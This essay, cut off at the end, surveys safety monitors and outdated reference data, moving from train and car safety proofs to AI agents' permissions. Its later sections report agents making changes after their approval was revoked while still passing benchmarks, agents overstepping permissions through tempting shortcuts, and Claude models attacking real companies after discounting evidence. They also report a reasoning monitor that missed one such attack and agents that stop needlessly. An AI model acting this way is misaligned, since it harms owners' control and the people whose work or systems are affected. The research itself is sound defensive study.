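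Euro NCAP's ratings are voluntary, and the legal test still measures distance. According to the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC, 2026), the European Commission plans a 2027 evaluation of the wider regulation that makes ISA compulsory. The Commission could use that evaluation to add a test by event.

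## What can a monitor guarantee when its picture of the world is wrong?

A rule for settling disagreements between sensors and stored data doesn't help when no sensor contradicts the data. Whether a car or train stays safe then depends on what its designers could guarantee beforehand. Some designers prove mathematically that a monitor keeps a system safe, but every such proof assumes that the world behaves as its model describes. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) write in *ModelPlex* that the proved properties hold if the real system fits the model, but that otherwise "all bets are off".

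### Where the argument breaks

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give a standard example. A train must not pass a stopping point *e*, which the network's scheduler assigns. The train's controller runs at least once every *T* seconds and may accelerate only if:

*x* + *vT* + *AT*²/2 + (*v* + *AT*)²/2*B* ≤ *e*

Here *x* is the train's position, *v* its speed, *A* its acceleration and *B* its braking rate. The left side is the point where the train would come to rest if it accelerated for *T* seconds and then braked. Engineers can use a theorem prover, which is software that checks every step of a proof, to show that a train obeying this rule never passes *e*.

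Suppose the train is at the 700-metre mark, travelling at 20 metres per second, with *A* = 0.5, *B* = 1 and *T* = 1. The left side is about 930 metres, which is less than the stored *e* of 1,000 metres, so the monitor lets the train accelerate. But a maintenance crew has closed the track from 900 metres onwards, and nobody has updated *e*. Even if the train brakes fully one second later, it stops about 30 metres inside the closed section.

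The proof contains no mistake. The whole safety argument has four steps:

1. The monitor allows acceleration only if the train can still stop by *e*.
2. Therefore the train never passes *e*.
3. The closed section begins at or beyond *e*.
4. Therefore the train never enters the closed section.

The theorem prover derives step 2 from step 1. Step 3 is a claim about the track that the proof doesn't support, and here it is false. For a car, a wrong map can make the same step false. A proof can show that the car stays inside the lanes its map marks as open, but not that those lanes are actually open.

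A conditional proof is still useful, partly because it forces designers to write down their assumptions. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) starts with the claim that a bouncing ball never rises above its starting height. This is false if someone throws the ball upwards, so the designer can prove it only after adding the assumption that the ball starts at rest, along with assumptions about gravity and the bounce. A designer who wrote down step 3 in the same way would at least know that somebody has to keep *e* up to date.

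### Switching to a simpler controller

Lui Sha pioneered the Simplex architecture, originally as a way to test new controllers safely on critical systems and to update control software while it was running, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025). The architecture combines a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. According to *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor switches to the simple controller when a proposed action may be unsafe and switches back once the system is safe and stable.

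This protects against a bad controller, but it protects against bad data only if the monitor and the simple controller can work without that data. An emergency stop triggered by lidar needs no map, but a fallback that pulls the car over may need one to find the edge of the road. Waymo's 2024 pole collision happened during an ordinary pullover, at a place where the map lacked a road edge.

Stored data can also affect the switching decision. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes monitors that use conditions calculated in advance. These monitors need little computation at runtime, but their guarantees depend on the accuracy of the underlying mathematical certificates. Other designs check each sequence of commands at runtime and use a stored safe plan if the check takes too long.

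In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) work out which information a safety layer can share with the system it guards. They start from a design in which a simple lidar detector backs up a learned obstacle detector. The lidar detector always finds obstacles within proven limits of height and distance, and it stops the car if the learned detector has missed one.

Suppose both detectors depend on the same earlier processing stage. If that stage and the learned detector are both faulty, the chance of an unsafe outcome rises from zero to *f*₁ × *f*₃. Here *f*₁ is the chance that a fault in the learned detector spreads to the planner, and *f*₃ is the chance that a fault in the shared stage spreads to the lidar detector. If faults always spread, an unsafe outcome is certain, so Bansal and colleagues rule out this kind of sharing. By the same reasoning, a monitor that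 guards a planner should not depend on the planner's map. Autoware would break this rule because its planner and validator receive the same map.

Full separation can cause needless braking. The original lidar layer has no information about lanes, so it brakes for a parked car in the next lane. Bansal and colleagues reduce this by giving the layer the learned system's lane detection. The car then brakes for obstacles in its own lane, releases the throttle for those in adjacent lanes, and ignores the rest. They prove that this sharing is safe when only the obstacle detector fails, because the obstacle detector doesn't use the lane detector's output.

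If lane detection fails too, sharing it raises the chance of failure. With an invented 50% chance that each fault spreads, the paper's formulas give a 50% chance of failure with full separation, 62.5% with shared lane detection and 75% with no safety layer. The paper argues that a car with wrong lane data is dangerous anyway, so correct lane detection is as basic an assumption as working brakes. This assumption is reasonable on an ordinary road, but roadworks can shift the lanes. A detector that follows the old paint could report that an obstacle directly ahead is in the next lane, and the car would then only release the throttle.

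The proof also uses "independent" narrowly, to mean that neither function uses the other's output. Both use the same cameras and lidar, so heavy snow could cause both to fail. The proof excludes that case by assuming that every sensor gives correct measurements. It also assumes that obstacles don't move.

### Checking that the model still fits

ModelPlex checks, while the system runs, whether the world still behaves as the verified model predicts. Mitsch and Platzer illustrate this with a water tank. A controller sets the flow *f* into the tank and must keep the water level *x* at or below a maximum *m*. The controller runs at least every *ε* seconds, so the largest safe inflow is (*m* − *x*) ÷ *ε*. With 95 litres in a 100-litre tank and a ten-second cycle, that is 0.5 litres per second.

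Checking only whether the water has passed *m* would be too late, because the tank would already have overflowed. Mitsch and Platzer instead test whether any run of the model could lead from the last measured state to the current one. This is too slow to work out from scratch on every cycle, so a theorem prover reduces it beforehand to simple arithmetic, and the conditions it can't prove in advance become the runtime check. For the tank, the main conditions are:

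- −1 ≤ *f* ≤ (*m* − *x*) ÷ *ε*
- new level = *x* + *f* × *t*
- 0 ≤ *t* ≤ *ε*

If the controller chooses 0.4 litres per second for ten seconds, the level should rise from 95 to 99 litres. A reading of 97 means the model no longer fits, perhaps because of a leak, and the system switches to a fallback action. Practical versions allow for sensor error. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems that sensors can only partly observe.

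A *model monitor* checks whether the world matches the model. A *controller monitor* tests each proposed action before it takes effect. The system may already be unsafe when the model monitor detects a mismatch, so a *prediction monitor* also tests whether the next state could be unsafe if the world departs from the model by up to a set amount.

None of these checks measures *m*, which is a stored number. Suppose an inspector lowers the permitted level to 90 litres and nobody updates *m*. The water still rises as the model predicts, so every check passes even when the level goes over the new limit. If someone installs a smaller, 97-litre tank, the level stops at 97 when the model predicts 99. The model monitor catches this error, but only after water has spilled. Mitsch and Platzer show how to add a check that other values stay constant, but a number that was wrong from the start would pass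 that check too.

ModelPlex can therefore detect a wrong entry only if the entry affects what the sensors should measure. If a train's route data gives the wrong gradient, the train will speed up or slow down more than the model predicts. But if a map doesn't show that a lane is closed, a car could drive between the cones and its motion would still fit the model, because a closed lane can have the same slope and grip as an open one.

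### Shields that allow for a wrong model

A shield does a similar job in reinforcement learning, where a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) describes shielding as a counterpart to Simplex. The shield blocks actions that are too risky, using a model that lists the possible states, the available actions and the probability of each result. Traditional shields need the correct probabilities in advance.

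Some newer shields use a range for each probability instead of a single estimate. If an action has between a 10% and a 30% chance of leading to disaster, and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield uses the 30% figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses the 10% figure and allows it. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that their cautious shield meets its safety target whenever the true probabilities lie within the ranges. In their simulations with limited data, the cautious shields met the target, while shields built on single estimates frequently missed it. They ran only 15 test episodes for each measurement, averaged over three training runs, so the proof is stronger evidence than the simulations. With too little data, they couldn't build a cautious shield at all.

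They also point out that an outcome can be possible even if it has never been observed. If an outcome has not occurred in 1,000 trials, its true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. They therefore have to assume either that their list of possible outcomes is complete or that every possible outcome has some minimum probability, so the guarantee again depends on an assumption the data can't establish.

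Feng and colleagues allow for data that becomes less reliable. When the slope of the track is unknown, their shield measures its effect on the train and keeps an upper bound on that effect. The bound loosens as the train moves away from the measured spot. If the effect can change by at most 0.001 metres per second squared per metre of track, the bound is 0.1 metres per second squared looser after 100 metres. This is a good way to handle old data, but it works only for facts that change gradually, and a lane can go from open to closed in one step.

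*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) handles changed conditions by estimating hidden quantities such as friction and mass while a simulated robot moves. This helps when a change affects the robot's motion, but like ModelPlex, the method can't detect changes in rules.

### An experiment with a shield that learns

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested a shield that starts without the probabilities and estimates them during training. It recalculated its estimates every 1,000 episodes and normally allowed only actions that left at least a 95% chance of staying safe for the next 100 steps. If no action met that standard, it allowed those closest to the safest one. The researchers repeated the training 100 times in each of five simulated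 environments. The table shows how often the finished agent had an unsafe episode, and its average reward, which is comparable only within a row.

| Environment | Unsafe episodes, no shield | Unsafe episodes, learning shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, learning shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity (visit checkpoints near a gravity well) | 99.2% | 3.9% | 30.35 | 8.27 |
| Crossroads (choose a safe road or a risky one) | 40.1% | 0.0% | 9.57 | 5.12 |
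| Antlion (walk around a predator) | 9.0% | 4.5% | 6.62 | 5.27 |
| Sinkholes (reach goals among holes) | 3.7% | 3.6% | 65.62 | 57.05 |
| Aircraft (avoid another plane) | 7.3% | 8.3% | 14.36 | 14.89 |

The shield prevented most of the danger in the most dangerous environment, but it greatly reduced the agent's reward. It made almost no difference in the sinkhole environment, and it made the aircraft agent slightly less safe. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the aircraft agent finds a mediocre route early and gathers data on it, so that route appears safer than routes the agent has hardly tried. The shield then keeps the agent on that route. A shield can therefore preserve its own errors by controlling which data the agent gathers.

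Updating the shield's estimates more often made the agent safer in one task and less safe in another. When the shield updated every 250 episodes instead of every 2,000, unsafe episodes fell from 8.2% to 0.0% in the gravity task but rose from 7.0% to 12.9% in the aircraft task. Safety also depended on how far ahead the shield looked. In the crossroads task, where each road is 100 steps long, a shield that looked 75 steps ahead or fewer left the agent unsafe in 40.1% of episodes, no better than having no shield.

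The experiment only partly solves the problem of a wrong map. The shield had correct information from the start about which outcomes were possible, and the simulated world never changed. It could correct probabilities that had been wrong all along, but Brorholt and colleagues did not design it for data that goes out of date. The agent also gathered data during training by taking a random action on about one step in 20, even if the shield would have blocked it, which a car on a public road can't do.

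### One wrong map, two failed safeguards

Suppose a planner makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 cases and the monitor misses 1 in 100 of those errors (both rates are invented). If the two fail independently, a dangerous path gets through once in 100,000 cases.

Now suppose both use one map, which is wrong in 5.5 cases in 100,000. This is about the rate at which the cars studied by Lambert and Hays met changed map tiles. If a wrong map always defeats both the planner and the monitor, the failure rate is:

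0.000055 + (0.999945 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.000065

That is about 6.5 in 100,000, and the map causes roughly 85% of the failures. The next table compares some possible improvements, assuming for separate maps that each is wrong at the same rate and that a wrong map always makes the part that uses it fail.

| Arrangement | Failures per 100,000 when the data is right | Failures per 100,000 from wrong data | Total |
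|---|---|---|---|
| Planner and monitor share one map | 1.0 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Same, but the monitor misses only 1 error in 1,000 | 0.1 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Same as the starting case, plus an independent check that catches nine wrong maps in ten | 1.0 | 0.55 | 1.6 |
| Separate maps with independent errors | 1.0 | 0.06 | 1.1 |
| Separate maps that share a fifth of their errors | 1.0 | 1.15 | 2.1 |

Making the monitor ten times better removes about a seventh of the failures, whereas a mediocre check on the map removes three-quarters of them, provided the check's errors are unrelated to the map's.

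The assumption that every wrong map is dangerous is pessimistic. If only one wrong map in ten causes both safeguards to fail, the total with a shared map falls to about 1.6 in 100,000, which is still more than 50% higher than the independent estimate.

A shared fault is not always the main source of risk. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) modelled cases where perception and driving policy, including safety monitors, both fail on the same hazard. These joint failures had little effect on overall safety because perception rarely failed. Overall safety depended most on how often the driving policy failed after perception had worked correctly. In the invented example, the map is the main source of risk because a wrong map is more common than two separate errors at once.

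If nothing is known about how the failures are related, the lowest safe upper bound on the rate at which both occur together is the smaller of the two individual rates. For this planner and monitor, that is 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the estimate that assumes independence. Solko-Breslin and colleagues calculate bounds of this kind for AI agents, because methods that assume independence can "severely underestimate risk" when an agent uses several tools in a row. Their method can also account for knowledge that some errors are independent, or that they tend to occur together or apart.

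### How separate are two sources?

Separate data helps a great deal in these calculations if the errors are independent, but independence is hard to establish. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) estimates that testing a complete driving system for rare sensing mistakes would take more than a billion hours, equivalent to recording 3.3 million cars for a year. It therefore relies on sensing systems being approximately independent.

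Assuming that two systems fail independently greatly reduces the testing needed. If each fails once in about 32,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. But engineers would need a billion hours of driving to measure directly how often the systems fail together, so they have to use the design to argue that the failures are independent. The paper notes that fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidar. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, a 2025 paper on redundancy and residual risk, likewise concludes that different types of sensor can often reduce shared weaknesses but not remove them entirely.

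Two maps from different companies can also share errors. Suppose a city surveys its kerbs and puts one of them a metre out of place. Two companies license the survey and sell it in their own formats and under their own names. A car that compares the two maps will not detect the error, because both show the kerb in the same wrong place. To judge whether maps are independent, a buyer needs to know who measured each feature and when, as well as who sold the map.

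Maps from separate surveys can still be wrong in the same way. If two teams survey a road in spring and a crew closes a lane in autumn, both maps are out of date. A second map can protect against one surveyor's mistake, but protecting against outdated data requires a source newer than the change, such as live detection or a closure notice.

A second source also costs money to build and maintain, and it adds false blocks. If the monitor's own map is wrong as often as the planner's, the monitor could block a good path up to once every 540 km of city driving.

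### Does the check need a check?

If a model needs a monitor to check it, the monitor presumably needs checking too, and so does whatever checks the monitor. ModelPlex also has this problem, because it depends on sensors, the computer that runs it, a theorem prover and stored numbers such as *m*.

Engineers can reduce the software part of the problem. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) used three theorem provers to connect a verified model to the program that controls a real robot, and they used one of the provers to verify another. More proof can't settle whether the model matches the physical environment, and as Mitsch and Platzer put it, "there will never quite be a perfect model". The *VeriPhy* monitors therefore check the match at runtime.

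The objection therefore rules out an unconditional guarantee, but a check can still reduce risk without being perfect or having a check of its own. In the invented example, the check that misses one wrong map in ten brings the total down to 1.6 failures in 100,000. A monitor that shared the planner's map would leave 5.5, even if it never made a mistake with a correct map. A second program that uses the same map adds very little, but another check is worth adding if it can catch errors that the existing ones would miss.

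Every guarantee needs some assumption because, as Mitsch and Platzer note, no guarantee is possible if the real system can depart from the model without limit. An assumption is a reasonable place to stop if people can test it without relying on the system itself and the remaining risk is acceptable. For example, a mapping team could test the claim that fewer than 5.5 map tiles in 100,000 are wrong. To support it with 95% confidence, surveyors would have to check about 54,500 tiles, chosen at random in proportion to traffic, and find no errors. That is expensive but possible, though the result would start to go out of date as soon as they finished. A car should not depend on the claim that no lane will close without notice, because nobody can test that in advance.

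For a rule, such as a lane closure, the checking ends with whoever has the authority to change it.

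## How do an AI agent's permissions go out of date?

An AI agent has permission to run a command or pay a supplier because somebody decided to allow it. The monitor's record of that decision goes out of date if the person changes their mind. It can also go out of date while the decision stands, if the script, the agent or the task has changed since the person made it.

### From a tool call to a verdict

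Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a well-documented example of a permission system. The language model can't run a command by itself. It issues a tool call, and the surrounding program intercepts the call and checks it. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the checks run in this order:

1. Hooks, which are custom scripts that a user or organization adds, can block the call.
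2. A matching "deny" rule blocks it.
3. A matching "ask" rule sends it to a person, or to the approval code of the application that runs the agent.
4. The current permission mode may settle it. One mode approves almost everything, and another has a separate AI model review the action.
5. A matching "allow" rule approves it.
6. Any call that is still undecided goes to the person or the application.

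The "allow" rules are an allowlist, and users build much of it as they work. When Claude Code asks to run a project's tests, one of the options is "Yes, and don't ask again". If the user picks it, the program saves a rule to a settings file, and the rule covers future sessions anywhere in that repository, according to Anthropic's page on permissions. An approval to edit files lasts only until the session ends. Because the program enforces the rules, an instruction that persuades the model to attempt something doesn't change what the program allows.

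A saved rule for a command matches the command's text. For example, the rule for running tests may contain only the words "npm test", and that command runs whatever script the project currently defines as its test. This is convenient because developers edit their tests constantly, but it means the user's approval also covers code written after they gave it.

Agents that keep information between tasks store permissions in more places than a settings file. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) count consent records and login credentials, along with memory, as part of an agent's lasting state. They give the example of a stored credential that still grants access "long after the user intended it to lapse". They reviewed 435 works and found that researchers had focused more on how agents accumulate and retrieve such state than on how to govern or withdraw it.

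### What can change behind an approval

A monitor usually checks only part of what the approver had in mind, so the rest can change without affecting the verdict.

| What changes | Example | What still passes the check |
|---|---|---|
| The content behind a name | Someone rewrites a script after a user has approved it | The script's name and location |
| The policy | A company tightens its rules while an approved action waits in a queue | The approval attached to the action |
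| The person's authority | A manager approves a payment, then moves to a job without that power | The approval on file |
| The agent | The agent gains a tool with network access | The agent's name and session |
| The purpose of the task | The agent finishes testing a program and starts to publish it | The permission to change the repository |

The content a name refers to can also be a software package, a website or a tool's description. A tool can keep its name and description while the remote service it uses changes completely.

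An approver can also withdraw an approval while everything else stays the same. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an agent that prepares to install a new version of some software, but the owner then revokes the only approval. Neither the software nor its destination has changed, so a check for changes to them passes. Jenkins, a tool that automates software builds, once had a fault of this kind that let it rebuild a run after someone had revoked the approval for the run's script.

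A monitor can also combine several current facts into a permission that nobody gave. Suppose one manager approves a change to version 7 of a record. The record moves on to version 8, and a second manager approves the change to that version but then withdraws the approval. The first manager's approval is still in force, and the second manager's names the current version. A monitor that doesn't check whether a single approval meets both conditions could allow the change. Santos-Grueiro found this error only in constructed tests, not in real products.

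A change of purpose is the hardest to detect because nothing in the software has to change. Someone who lets an agent search a mailbox to find an invoice has not agreed to every later search. If the monitor stores only "may search the mailbox", it can't distinguish the search for the invoice from later searches for other purposes. The stored permission left out the purpose from the start, but the omission begins to matter only when the task changes.

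An agent can overstep even when its permission is current, in which case refreshing the permission would not help. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, built 648 tasks that each had a permitted route and a tempting shortcut outside the agent's permission. In one, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email had the contact details it needed but searched a manager's mailbox for more. Of the 13 models tested, those that completed at least 90% of tasks overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. Cao and colleagues designed the tasks to tempt the models, so these rates do not describe ordinary use.

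### Seventeen security advisories

Santos-Grueiro searched security advisories, the notices that vendors publish about flaws, to find out how approvals fail in real products. An advisory qualified if it named three things: a version that fixed the flaw; an approval, allowlist entry or policy; and a lasting effect outside what that approval, entry or policy covered. The rules, set before the reading began, excluded command-parsing errors, forged approvals and actions that ran without any approval.

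Of the seventeen advisories that qualified, thirteen concern the agent OpenClaw, two the code editor Cursor and two Claude Code. Santos-Grueiro left out another four as open to dispute. As a check, an AI agent applied the same rules to all 21 and agreed on 18.

In five of the seventeen, an approval outlived a change:

- Someone edited the command behind an approved connection to a tool server.
- Someone rewrote an approved script.
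- A change to the computer's search path made an approved command name lead to a different program.
- A link inside the file system changed, so an approved folder led somewhere else.
- An operator tightened the policy after an action had joined a queue, and the action ran anyway.

In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval had never covered. In some, the approval screen or the saved record left out part of the command. In others, the product applied an approval to the wrong folder or machine. One plugin came from the latest version of its code, although the user had approved a specific earlier version. The data in these cases was incomplete or misapplied, so a fresh copy of the same approval would have failed in the same way.

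Each of the seventeen fixes checks a single fact, usually when the action runs. Seven of them also make the saved approval more detailed or show more information to the person who gives it.

The split of twelve to five suggests that staleness accounts for a minority of the problem, but it is weak evidence about agents in general. Most of the advisories come from one product, and Santos-Grueiro did the classification and does not estimate a failure rate. Advisories may also undercount stale approvals, because a vendor publishes one when it accepts that its product has a flaw, and a product that runs a changed script under an old approval may be working as documented.

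### What agents do when a permission disappears

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice that they have lost a permission. Five models worked through 18 tasks in which they read records, prepared a change and then made it. Their instructions allowed the change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The agent received no signal, received a factual notice, or had a tool for looking up the current status.

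The table shows how often the agent completed the task with an unauthorized change when no monitor was in place. The figures for Claude Fable 5 leave out runs in which its provider refused to answer.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
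| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

A notice stopped nearly all the unauthorized changes by three of the models. But in 12 of Qwen's 15 failures, the agent had submitted the change together with the preparation step, before any notice could reach it.

The status tool helped only if the agent used it. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and its unauthorized changes fell from 25 to 2. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 12 runs and improved much less.

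Reading the records more closely would have solved only part of the problem. With their ordinary tools, the agents could have found 14 of the 36 changes, such as a new version of a record. The other 22 removed an approval or the right to use a particular route, which those tools could not detect. Even when a change was visible, the agents often went ahead. Gemma did so in 13 of the 14 cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 8.

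The tasks were synthetic and each ran once per condition, so small differences between models mean little. The gap between the no-signal and notice conditions is too large to dismiss for those reasons, and it appeared in all five models.

An agent can act on a revoked permission and still pass a standard test. In three customer-service tasks from *τ*-bench, a common test of agents, Santos-Grueiro revoked the agent's permission just before its first change to an account. Every model except Qwen made the forbidden change in all three runs. The official scoring program gave full marks each time because it checks only the final state of the database.

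The same thing happened in programming tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet fixed real bugs and, in 12 cases, published the fix after the owner had revoked permission to publish. All 12 fixes passed their tests. The publishing service had checked that its copy of the code was unchanged but had not checked that the approval was still valid. When it checked both, it blocked every publication whose approval had been revoked.

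Sometimes an agent has no chance to notice that its permission has gone out of date. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, gives the model the state of a record when the model requests a change. It waits for a person's approval and then runs the change without checking the record again. In 23 test runs, the owner changed something during that wait, and all 28 waiting changes went ahead without valid permission.

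An agent can make its own approval out of date. All five models submitted two changes together, both approved for version 7 of a record. The first change created version 8, so the second ran under an approval for an old version, even though nobody else had changed the record.

A drawback of warning an agent more bluntly is that it may also stop when nothing is wrong. An agent that always stops avoids false permits but does no work. In a separate test, the models received an explicit flag when a required fact was no longer valid and had to choose whether to go ahead or stop. Qwen went ahead in 207 of 215 flagged cases. Gemma and Sonnet never did, but each also stopped in more than half of the 54 cases where nothing was wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped in all 54 because it said someone should check again, although the test did not allow rechecking.

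### When the agent itself changes

These tests changed the permission and kept the agent the same. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) considers the reverse case. It describes a programming agent that has permission to find out why a test fails. The agent saves text from an untrustworthy source as a rule for future use, replaces a local test with one that uses the network, and hands the next stage to a second agent. If the original permission still applies, it now belongs to a system that the user never assessed.

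The user could tie the permission to an exact fingerprint of the agent, computed from all its software and stored data. Any change to either would cancel the permission, but an agent that saves a note after each task would then need a new approval every time. If one change in 1,000 matters, the user would face 999 needless requests for each useful one.

Asking the user to confirm every action has the same weakness, and people who approve requests all day stop reading them. A permission that lasts for a whole session avoids the interruptions, but it involves no check on whether the agent has changed. Zhang and Zhang conclude that "bitwise identity is too strict and session identity too weak".

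They propose fixing two limits when the user grants the permission. A ceiling sets the most that the agent may ever do, and an envelope lists the changes to the agent that the permission can survive. At any time, the agent's active permissions are:

active permissions = requested permissions ∩ ceiling

The symbol ∩ means that only items on both lists count. Suppose the ceiling allows an agent to read a repository, edit its source files and run local tests. If the agent requests permission to edit files and publish the result, it can receive only permission to edit. It can give up permissions freely, but to gain one that the ceiling allows, it must meet conditions the user set in advance, such as a record of passed tests. No record of good performance can raise the ceiling, partly because the agent may have produced that record itself.

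The envelope works separately. Suppose it allows the agent to add notes to its memory but not to gain new network tools. If the agent gains a network tool, the monitor suspends the whole permission, even if the agent's next action is only to read a file.

Zhang and Zhang prove that changes to the agent can't make its effects exceed the limits users have set. The proof assumes, among other things, that every protected action goes through the monitor, that the agent can't alter the monitor, and that the monitor's information about the agent covers everything the agent can currently do.

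They also show what happens when the monitor's description of the agent is out of date. In their example, the agent's software reloads its settings and gains a network tool, but the monitor isn't notified. The agent then runs an apparently local test that sends its output to an outside server. The monitor's old description lists no network tool, so the monitor allows the test and will keep allowing it. That description is also reference data, and it is out of date even though the permission record is still exactly what the user approved.

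A good envelope is hard to write. Two changes that are harmless separately, such as a new software component and an edit to a settings file, can together open a network connection. A company that hosts a model can also replace it without the monitor detecting the change. Zhang and Zhang call the general problem unsolved. They did not measure how often permissions outlive a relevant change, or how many extra requests their scheme would cause, so its practical advantage over a simple fingerprint is unproven.

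### A wrong description inside the agent

An agent can also act on bad reference data of its own. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security exercises. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access. This was wrong from the start, rather than out of date, because someone had misconfigured the test environment.

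In these incidents, the agent, not a monitor, relied on the wrong description. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear signs that they were real, and uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target.

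The false statement only partly explains what the models did. In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to believe their targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that they had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing and had been reckless about possible harm. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A correct description would probably have prevented some of the harm, but discounting contrary evidence is a separate fault in the model.

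The error can also spread from the agent to a monitor. Anthropic later tested a monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards. It caught the other incidents in the test but missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A monitor that relies on the agent's description of the world shares the agent's mistakes, much as a monitor that uses the same map as a planner shares the planner's mistakes.

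### Where the comparison with maps breaks down

An AI agent's permissions fail in many of the same ways as a driverless car's map. The car can often correct its map by looking at the road, because even a temporary closure usually has cones, but a withdrawn approval may leave no sign outside the owner's records. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, 22 of the 36 changes left no such sign.

Letting live observations overrule the stored record would also be dangerous here. An agent reads web pages, emails and files, and any of them could contain a false claim that a manager has approved something. If the agent or its monitor accepted such claims, anyone who could send the agent a message could give it new permissions. Letting observations restrict a permission is much safer than letting them extend it. If an email mentions a cancelled contract, the agent has good reason to pause a payment and ask, but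 it shouldn't make a payment just because an email mentions a new contract.

An attacker may rewrite a script precisely because it is on an agent's allowlist, so past rates of change are a poor guide to future ones. A script that has stayed the same for five years may change on the day an attacker learns that an agent runs it without asking. Road maps, by contrast, usually go out of date for reasons unrelated to the cars that use them. Lambert and Hays could estimate how often a car meets a changed piece of road, and use of the road does little to alter that figure.

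Permissions are easier to check than road lanes in one respect, because a permission often has an owner who can say exactly whether it still applies. No office has a perfect record of every lane, and glare or worn paint can make the markings hard to read. But a permission's owner can confirm only what they know. A manager can confirm that an agent may still run the monthly payment script without knowing that someone edited the script last night.

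## Does checking again just before the action solve the problem?

A second check just before the action helps with outdated permissions only if it uses fresher records than the first and nothing can change between that check and the action.

Security engineers call this weakness the gap between time of check and time of use. A monitor checks a fact, the fact changes, and the system acts on the old answer. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, built 66 tasks to test AI agents for it and found the weakness in 12% of the agents' action sequences. They then reworded the agents' instructions, watched the checked data for changes, and merged separate tool calls into one. Together, these measures reduced the figure only to 8%. Agents that browse the web often have the problem, because a page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

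*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a July survey, found only two papers devoted to this gap. In September, *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) listed seven recent systems that move the check closer to the action.

### Two payments from one budget

Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, give the example of a team that is allowed to spend up to 10 credits a day and has already spent 9. Two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit, from different accounts.

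1. The monitor checks the first request. The total would be 10, which is within the limit, so it allows the transfer.
2. Before that transfer goes through, the monitor checks the second request. The records still show 9 credits spent, so it allows this one too.
3. Both transfers go through, and the team has spent 11 credits.

Both verdicts were correct when the monitor gave them. A database that looks for conflicting changes to the same account would find none, because the transfers conflict only in their combined effect on the team's total.

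A second check doesn't necessarily help. If the monitor rechecks both requests before either transfer goes through, it reads a total of 9 credits spent each time. The check and the transfer have to happen as one step, so that the monitor checks the second request only after the first transfer has raised the total to 10.

Peng and Wu's system, MasuGate, does this with locks. The software that manages the budget declares in advance which stored facts each rule reads and which facts each action changes. When a request arrives, MasuGate locks the relevant facts, applies the rule, carries out the action if the rule allows it, and releases the lock. Requests that depend on the same budget are processed one at a time, without delaying requests on other budgets.

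Simpler methods can provide the same safety. One lock over the whole system would work, but unrelated requests would have to wait for each other. A programmer could also write the budget rule into the payment software, but then every policy change would require editing code that the whole system has to trust. Across five sample policy changes, that approach required changing 22 lines of trusted code, compared with 4 for MasuGate.

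In one test, 256 requests competed for a budget with room for 50. About 80 went through with a separate check before each transfer, compared with exactly 50 with MasuGate. MasuGate was slightly slower than a single lock when transfers were almost instant, but when each one involved 10 milliseconds of work, it completed 86 transfers a second and the lock completed 53.

Peng and Wu also simulated a purchasing department and compared MasuGate with two existing tools for governing agents. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit completed about 72 orders per run, roughly 13 of them on outdated authorizations. Omnigent completed about 108, including 41 on outdated authorizations, and MasuGate completed about 71, with none. Microsoft's toolkit reliably enforced the daily cost limit that it tracked itself, but not the team budgets and stock levels stored in a separate database.

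The orders were scripted, with no language model involved, and Peng and Wu chose how to connect the two rival tools. The failures are therefore stronger evidence against checking in one place and acting in another than against the tools themselves.

### Keeping an approval usable while someone decides

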